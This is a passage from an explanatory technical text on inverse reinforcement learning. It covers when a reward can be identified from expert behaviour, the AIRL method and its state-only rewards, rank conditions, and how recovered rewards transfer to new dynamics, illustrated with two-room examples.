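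Links aren't enough to recover the reward when the next state is random. Suppose there are three rooms in a row. In each, one action leads to the middle room and the other leads to the left or right room with equal probability. All three rooms are linked, but the expert can't make the left room more likely without making the right room more likely by the same amount, so we can't tell from its choices which of the two it prefers. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 4.5, −0.5 and −5.5 from left to right produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0 everywhere.

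Fu and colleagues' adversarial method tries to separate a state-only reward from a potential by learning both at once. Kang shows that with deterministic dynamics and perfect training, their sum is log π(a|s), which the researcher could have found by counting actions. Splitting this sum correctly still requires the true reward to be state-only and the links to connect the environment, and the training procedure does nothing more to identify the reward.

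### Which experts a state-only reward can explain

A state-only reward may fail to explain the expert at all. By Cao and colleagues' Theorem 5, one exists if and only if some values v satisfy, for every state s and every pair of actions a and a',

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a')\big]\,v(s')$$

R(s) cancels here, as it did for optimal policies, so only the value of the next state can explain a preference between actions. In wiring X, the log-odds of heading for room 1 must therefore equal 0.9(v(room 1) − v(room 2)) in each room. This value is the same for both rooms, so a solution exists only if the expert heads for room 1 with the same probability from each.

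Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. The expert's policy has two free parameters, one probability per room. A state-only reward also has two, but adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change behaviour, so only their difference matters. State-only rewards can therefore explain only a one-parameter family of policies.

| Signature in wiring X | Numbers in the reward | Left free by the policy | Policies it can explain |
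|---|---|---|---|
| R(s,a,s') | 8 | 6 (4 impossible transitions, 2 for shaping) | all that use both actions |
| R(s,a) | 4 | 2 (shaping) | all that use both actions |
| R(s) | 2 | 1 (a constant) | those equally likely to head for room 1 from both rooms |

State-only rewards explain an even smaller share of policies in larger environments. With 100 states and 4 actions, a policy has 300 free parameters, while a state-only reward has at most 99 that affect behaviour.

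Suppose the expert switches rooms 90% of the time. It heads for room 1 with probability 0.1 from room 1 and 0.9 from room 2, so no state-only reward fits. If the researcher fits the most likely one anyway, the result is R1 = R2, which predicts that the expert chooses each room with probability 0.5 at every step. Cao and colleagues suggest solving the equations by least squares instead, which gives both rooms the same value. Their Theorem 1 then gives a reward that is 2.2 higher for switching than for staying. Because this reward depends on the action, the researcher can see that the state-only assumption was wrong.

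Sometimes the mistake can't be detected from the data. If the expert's true reward is for heading for room 1, as in the middle row of the earlier table, a state-only reward of 1 and −1 fits its behaviour perfectly. No other state-only reward fits, up to a constant, so the researcher gets a precise but wrong answer. More generally, Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the candidate rewards can only reduce ambiguity, but that this helps only if the true reward is among them. A reward is easiest to identify under the least expressive signature, but that signature is also the most likely to exclude the true reward.

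### What a deadline reveals

So far we have assumed that the expert acts forever. If its task instead ends after a fixed number of steps, its policy changes as the end approaches, and these changes give extra information about the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward stays the same over time and the researcher knows the final state's reward, the policies at different times can identify even a state-action reward up to a constant. In a deterministic environment, these policies are enough if the expert can stay in its starting state, it can reach every other state within d steps, and the task lasts at least d + 1 steps.

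For the two rooms, that means two steps. Suppose the expert starts in room 1 of wiring X, takes two actions, and receives no reward for the final state. On its first action, it stays in room 1 86% of the time under all three rewards in the earlier table. On its last action, the expert rewarded for being in room 1 has no reason to prefer either room, so it heads for each half the time. The expert rewarded for heading for room 1 still does so 86% of the time, and the expert with the rewards of −18 and 18 almost always does.

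The expert's choices at the last step therefore distinguish between explanations that a record with no last step could not. But the researcher has to be sure that the expert knew about the deadline, because an expert who expected to continue would choose as if there were none.

### An expert who never errs

A researcher learns much less from a perfectly optimal expert than from one that makes mistakes. If the optimal expert always heads for room 1 and its reward depends only on the state, the researcher learns that R1 > R2 but not by how much. The researcher can infer the size of the difference from an expert that makes mistakes, because it makes them less often when they would lose more reward. If that expert headed for room 1 in 99% of cases instead of 86%, the difference would be 5.1 instead of 2.

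With state-action rewards, an optimal expert's behaviour narrows down the reward even less. By Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues, the researcher can choose any value for each state, give the optimal actions the rewards that produce those values, and give every other action any reward too low to produce them. With values of 0 in both rooms, for example, heading for room 1 has a reward of 0, and heading for room 2 could have a reward of −0.01 or −1,000. The theorem assumes that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Otherwise an action it never takes might be just as good, and a reward of 0 everywhere would explain any behaviour.

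### Comparisons of what happened

Researchers can also ask people to compare short pieces of behaviour, called trajectory fragments. In a common model, the probability that a judge prefers fragment ζ₁ to fragment ζ₀ depends on their returns:

$$P(\zeta_1 \text{ preferred})=\frac{e^{\beta G(\zeta_1)}}{e^{\beta G(\zeta_0)}+e^{\beta G(\zeta_1)}}$$

A larger β means fewer mistakes. Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues shows that such comparisons identify the reward of every possible transition exactly. To prove it, they compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the judge prefers the transition with probability p, its reward is

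$$R(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a judge values getting through the door at 1 and getting stuck at −2. With β = 1, the judge prefers getting through over nothing 73% of the time, and getting stuck over nothing 12% of the time. The researcher can recover both rewards from these percentages, but could not recover either from the expert's choices.

An expert decides whether to try the door before it opens or sticks, so its choice can reflect only the average over both outcomes, even if the record shows what happened next. A judge compares outcomes that have already occurred, so it can rate them separately, but only if the fragment shows the next state. If each fragment ends as the agent reaches for the handle, successes and failures look the same.

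The theorem requires the judge to compare events such as opening a door with nothing at all, and it isn't obvious how a person should do that. If the judge compares only single transitions with each other, the researcher learns the differences between rewards, but the same constant could be added to every reward without changing the comparisons. If the judge sees only whole, endless trajectories from the start, the comparisons can't rule out some potential shaping. A potential that is the same in every start state changes all the returns by the same amount, so no comparison can detect it. The comparisons still rule out successor redistribution for transitions the agent can reach, because the trajectories include what happened at the door.

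The result also depends heavily on the model of the judge's mistakes, as Skalse and colleagues stress. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the fragments. Suppose an agent has one attempt at the door and nothing else gives a reward. A perfect judge ranks getting through above doing nothing, and doing nothing above getting stuck, whether the reward for getting stuck is −2 or −10. But the average reward for trying is 0.4 with the first value and −1.2 with the second, so the researcher can't tell from the rankings whether the agent should try.

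In some environments, the order is more informative. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1.9 when γ = 0.9. Taking the lower-reward action twice returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the other action once. A judge who reports this tie reveals the ratio of the rewards, leaving only their scale unknown.

### Choosing among the candidates

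When several rewards still fit, most methods return one of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the choice is arbitrary and that these methods don't estimate the loss if it is wrong. Any of the three rewards in the earlier table will do for training an agent in wiring X, because they all rank its policies identically. But they imply conflicting things about what the expert wants, so a report on the expert's motives should not include just one of them.

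Lazzati and Metelli propose keeping every candidate reward and choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case loss across them. If the candidate values for a stuck door are −2 and −10, trying the door loses 1.2 in the worst case (−10) and not trying it loses 0.4 (−2), so the agent should leave the door alone. If even the smallest worst-case loss is too high, the researcher needs more data, and each new piece of feedback can rule out some of the candidates.

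## Using a recovered reward under different dynamics

The main reason to recover a reward is to use it in a different environment, for example after a wall has moved or a robot has lost the use of a leg. Rewards that were interchangeable in training can lead to opposite behaviour in the new environment. If the agent only has to repeat the expert's behaviour in the same environment, any reward that fits that behaviour will do.

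The previous section gave three state-action rewards under which an expert in wiring X heads for room 1 86% of the time. Suppose the rooms now have wiring Y, where a1 switches rooms and a2 stays. The table shows how often an entropy-regularised agent would head for room 1 under each reward.

| The reward is for | Wiring X | Wiring Y |
|---|---|---|
| being in room 1 | 86% | 86% |
| taking a1 in room 1 and a2 in room 2 | 86% | 14% |
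| taking a2 in room 2 but not in room 1 | 86% | almost never |

If the expert wants to be in room 1, an agent optimizing the second or third reward goes to the wrong room in wiring Y, although no amount of data from wiring X could have ruled out either reward. Each is the first reward plus a shaping term fixed for each state and action under wiring X, and that term is no longer shaping once the dynamics change.

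### When the reward may depend on the next state

Transition rewards leave even more room for error. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and −1 for the outcomes average 0, as do rewards of −9 and 9, so an expert behaves the same way under both. If the first outcome's probability rises to 0.9, the averages become 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and −8.1 + 0.9 = −7.2. An agent that can get 0 by doing nothing should now take the action under the first pair of rewards and avoid it under the second.

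Other pairs of rewards could give any new average, because x and −x average 0 in training and 0.8x afterwards. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues extends this to whole environments. For any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any function L(s,a), successor redistribution can turn the true reward into one that has the same averages under the old dynamics but averages exactly L(s,a) under the new ones, for every state and action whose next-state probabilities have changed. The rewards for one state and action have to satisfy two linear equations, one for each average. These equations can't conflict, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

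The change in dynamics can be tiny. If the first outcome's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.501, rewards of x and −x average 0.002x, so x has to be 500 times the desired average. A researcher who knows that the true rewards are small can therefore limit the damage from small changes. That knowledge doesn't help between wirings X and Y, because every transition that happens in Y is impossible in X, so the data from X don't constrain its reward.

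The theorem applies to any data computable from the expert's action values, including the behaviour of every kind of expert discussed so far. It doesn't apply to noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments, which can reveal the reward of each outcome separately, though not the rewards of transitions that never happen in training. The theorem also requires a reward that depends on the next state, so if the reward is R(s,a), only the shaping problem remains.

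### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues tried to remove the shaping by learning a state-only reward. Their method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), trains a discriminator and an agent in turn, as GAIL does, but calculates D from a learned function f and the agent's current policy π:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so the agent maximises f plus an entropy bonus. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the best discriminator outputs D = 1/2 everywhere, so f = log π(a|s).

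If f can be any function of the state and action, this is all that the method learns. In wiring X, f is log 0.86 = −0.15 for heading for room 1 and log 0.14 = −1.95 for heading for room 2. Up to a constant, that is the second reward in the opening table, which fails in wiring Y. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

After training, the researcher keeps g as the reward and discards h, which absorbs the shaping. In wiring X, g is 0.05 in room 1 and −1.95 in room 2, and h is 2 in room 1 and 0 in room 2. For staying in room 1, these give 0.05 + 1.8 − 2 = −0.15, as required, and they also give the required values for the other three actions. The two values of g differ by 2, as do the true rewards of 1 and −1.

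Fu and colleagues call a recovered reward *disentangled* for a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They prove two theorems about this property:

- **Theorem 5.1:** If the true reward is state-only and the dynamics meet a certain condition, any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy is disentangled for all dynamics.
- **Theorem 5.2:** A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

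The second theorem holds only if the true reward is state-only, which the paper assumes in its appendix. Without that assumption, the theorem seems to imply that only state-only rewards can transfer. But if the true reward is a penalty for using a2, that reward is disentangled even though it depends on the action, because it has the same optimal policies as itself under all dynamics.

Even when the true reward depends only on the state, the theorem does not hold for recovered rewards of the form R(s,a,s'). Adding potential shaping to the true reward makes it depend on the next state but leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. The theorem does hold for recovered rewards of the form R(s,a). When all actions have the same effect, an agent with a state-only reward has no reason to prefer any of them, but a reward that depends on the action would give it a reason.

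### How well the state-only reward transferred

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where any action taken in one particular state earned a reward of 1. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while with a state-action g it recovered a shaped reward. They then replaced the transition probabilities with new ones. An agent planning with the state-only reward performed optimally, but one planning with the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

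"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also reports results on two simulated control tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going left around a wall in training and right around it in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked.

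In the second task, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forward, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs. It averaged 130.3 over five runs, compared with −58.8 for a policy that GAIL had learned from the intact ant. An agent trained on the true reward scored much higher, at 315.5.

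Restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself to make it transfer to new dynamics. On the disabled ant, an older adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories scored −43.4 with a state-only reward and −44.8 with a state-action reward. The restriction could also lower scores when the dynamics stayed the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one.

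### Which dynamics reveal a state-only reward

Like the test for deterministic environments in the previous section, Theorem 5.1 requires chains of links between all the states. But links aren't enough when the next state is random, as the example of three rooms in a row showed.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this condition with another:

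$$\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=|S|-1$$

P is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. Its rank is the number of linearly independent rows.

This condition doesn't work either, because averaging over actions hides how their effects differ. Suppose every entry of P for the two rooms is 0.5. Then P − I has rank 1, which satisfies the condition. An expert in wiring X who takes each action half the time produces this P, and its behaviour shows that the two rooms have equal rewards. But P is the same if both actions lead to each room with probability 0.5. The expert then can't influence where it goes, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the rooms' rewards.

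The test can also reject an environment in which the method would work. The paper's example of failure has three states. The agent can never leave two of them, and from the third it moves to each of the three with probability 1/3, so P − I has rank 1. But if the 1/3 probabilities come from an expert choosing equally among three actions, each leading to a different state, the expert's choices identify a state-only reward up to a constant. The condition in the previous section avoids both errors because it compares the actions' transition tables with each other.

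Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how often the rank condition holds when P is unknown. They drew each row of P at random, with all probability distributions equally likely, and studied the singular values of P − I, which measure how close the matrix is to losing rank. With high probability, one singular value is zero and the others are close to 1, so the condition holds. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave similar results, although wide barriers in a maze moved the singular values further from 1.

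The condition is even easier to meet than this suggests, because it holds whenever an agent following the expert's policy can eventually get from any state to any other. But meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that behaviour identifies the reward, so the fact that it is often met is weak evidence that rewards will transfer.

Other researchers had reported poor transfer with AIRL, which both papers attribute to the learning algorithm used inside it. The first shows that if the expert maximises return alone but the agent's algorithm adds an entropy bonus, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy in the old environment. Both recommend recovering the reward with PPO, which learns only from its current policy's experience, and then training in the new environment with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience.

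### An expert who dislikes effort

A better condition on the dynamics doesn't help if the expert also cares about its actions. Suppose each room has two levers, one for each action, and one lever in each room is stiff (a2 in room 1 and a1 in room 2). A person has no preference between the rooms but gets a reward of −1.8 for pulling a stiff lever. In wiring X, the loose lever always leads to room 1, and the person pulls it 86% of the time. As in the previous section, a state-only reward that is 2 higher in room 1 fits this behaviour perfectly.

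In wiring Y, the loose lever now leads to room 2, but the person still pulls it 86% of the time. An agent with the state-only reward heads for room 1 instead, so it pulls a stiff lever 86% of the time, about six times as often as the person would.

A state-action reward can represent a penalty for effort, but in a single environment the researcher can't distinguish it from shaped alternatives. One solution is to keep R(s,a) and collect more informative data.

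### Watching experts in several environments

In the opening table, the three rewards predict the same behaviour in wiring X but different behaviour in wiring Y, so a researcher who watches the same expert in both environments can tell the rewards apart.

Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments identify a state-action reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned their condition into one that is easy to check. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of that expert's unknown state values. Setting the two formulas equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, with 2|S| unknown values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour. The equations therefore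 identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

Here P¹ and P² are the transition tables for each action in the two environments, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. For wirings X and Y with γ = 0.9, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&1&-0.9\\0&0.1&-0.9&1\\1&-0.9&0.1&0\\-0.9&1&0&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

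In every row, the first two entries add up to 0.1, and so do the last two. Adding the first two columns and subtracting the last two therefore gives zero, and only multiples of this combination do. The rank is 3 = 2 × 2 − 1, so the two wirings are enough. Rolland and colleagues found that the condition held in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions.

Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a version with a safety margin. It requires the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each transition table. For X and Y that singular value is 0.2, so the conclusion holds for errors up to about 0.11.

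The two experts can also share one environment if they have different discount factors. The condition is then the same as for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert. Wiring X meets this condition, so adding a second, less patient expert there would be enough. With γ = 0.5, an expert who wants to be in room 1 heads there only 73% of the time, because future rewards count for less. An expert who avoids stiff levers still heads to room 1 86% of the time, because the effort is immediate.

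All of this assumes a reward of the form R(s,a). With transition rewards, an expert in wiring Y reveals nothing about the rewards in wiring X, because the two wirings share no transitions.

#### When some of the reward stays hidden

Rolland and colleagues prove that a researcher can't fully identify the reward from experts, however many environments are used, if part of the state changes by itself, unaffected by the actions or the rest of the state. The automatic light in the two rooms is an example. The hidden rewards of 9 in the dark and −10 in the light don't affect the expert's behavior while the light stays automatic. But if the new environment has a light switch, an expert with these rewards would keep the light off, while one without them would have no reason to.

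A researcher with a particular new environment in mind may therefore not need to recover the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues give another rank condition for when every reward that fits the observed experts also produces the right policy in a specified third environment. They tested it on a 400-state grid where random wind pushed the agent. The reward was never fully identifiable, but four experts under different wind distributions were enough to train an optimal agent for other wind distributions.

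In their other example, the expert is a firm that cares about the cost of its actions. It chooses how much to invest, while its productivity varies regardless of what it does. Observing two firms with the same reward but different productivity risk was not enough to identify the reward, since the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and the amount invested. With this assumption, they recovered the weights exactly, including the −1 for investment.

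Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour set a stricter standard, requiring every reward that fits to produce the expert's behaviour under all dynamics close to the original ones and all levels of a safety constraint. For entropy-regularised experts, they prove that this requires identifying the state-action reward up to a constant. Data from one environment isn't enough to do so if any R(s,a) is possible, but it is enough if the reward is a combination of known features and no such combination looks like shaping or the safety cost.

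A reward inferred without accounting for a constraint on the expert can give wrong predictions once the constraint is removed. In one example, an expert in a single state has rewards of 0 and 2 for two actions, but a rule limits the second action to 75% of choices, and the expert chooses it exactly that often. A researcher who ignores the rule infers a reward difference of log 3 ≈ 1.1 instead of 2. Without the rule, the expert would choose the second action 88% of the time, but the inferred reward still predicts 75%.

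### Choosing which environments to watch

Demonstrations often need a skilled person, while the environment can be easy to change. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can alter the weight of an object or the friction of a surface. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration from a fixed list.

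The method first cycles through the whole list of dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics expected to add the most information. It measures this by calculating how strongly the expert's policy under each dynamics would respond to changes in the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. For example, after many demonstrations in wiring X, most of the remaining uncertainty would be about the shaping. Changing the shaping would affect the expert's policy in Y but not in X, so the method would choose Y.

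Villin and colleagues measure transfer by the largest loss across the listed dynamics. Loss is how much worse the agent does than the expert would under the true reward. They prove that after the warm-up, the largest loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are listed, although a longer list can require a longer warm-up. The guarantee requires the warm-up to take at most half the rounds and limits the number of demonstrations in each round.

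In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes with 49 squares each. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. Villin and colleagues report this fivefold saving, but their guarantee doesn't cover the version without a warm-up. The version with a warm-up had a higher loss until about 60 demonstrations, when it caught up.

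The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that none of the squares it can reach is better than the others.

In another experiment, the learner received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten random environments that differed from each other by varying amounts. Villin and colleagues then measured the largest loss across 1,000 new environments.

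| How the learner chose the dynamics | Largest loss in new environments |
|---|---|
| most informative, no warm-up | 0.126 |
| most informative, after a warm-up | 0.136 |
| cycling through the list | 0.196 |
| one environment throughout | 0.244 |

When all the environments on the list revealed the same things about the reward, choosing among them gave no advantage.

The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and that the expert is entropy-regularised with a known level of randomness. If the assumed level is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but with an additional error. The experiments used only environments small enough to solve exactly. The method has to compute an optimal policy for each environment, which takes a lot of computation when there are many.

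For dynamics that aren't on the list, the bound on the loss has an extra term for whatever about the reward can't be learned from any listed environment. More demonstrations in those environments don't reduce this term. For example, if the light is automatic in every listed room, the learner can't find out whether the expert prefers the dark until someone adds a room with a switch.
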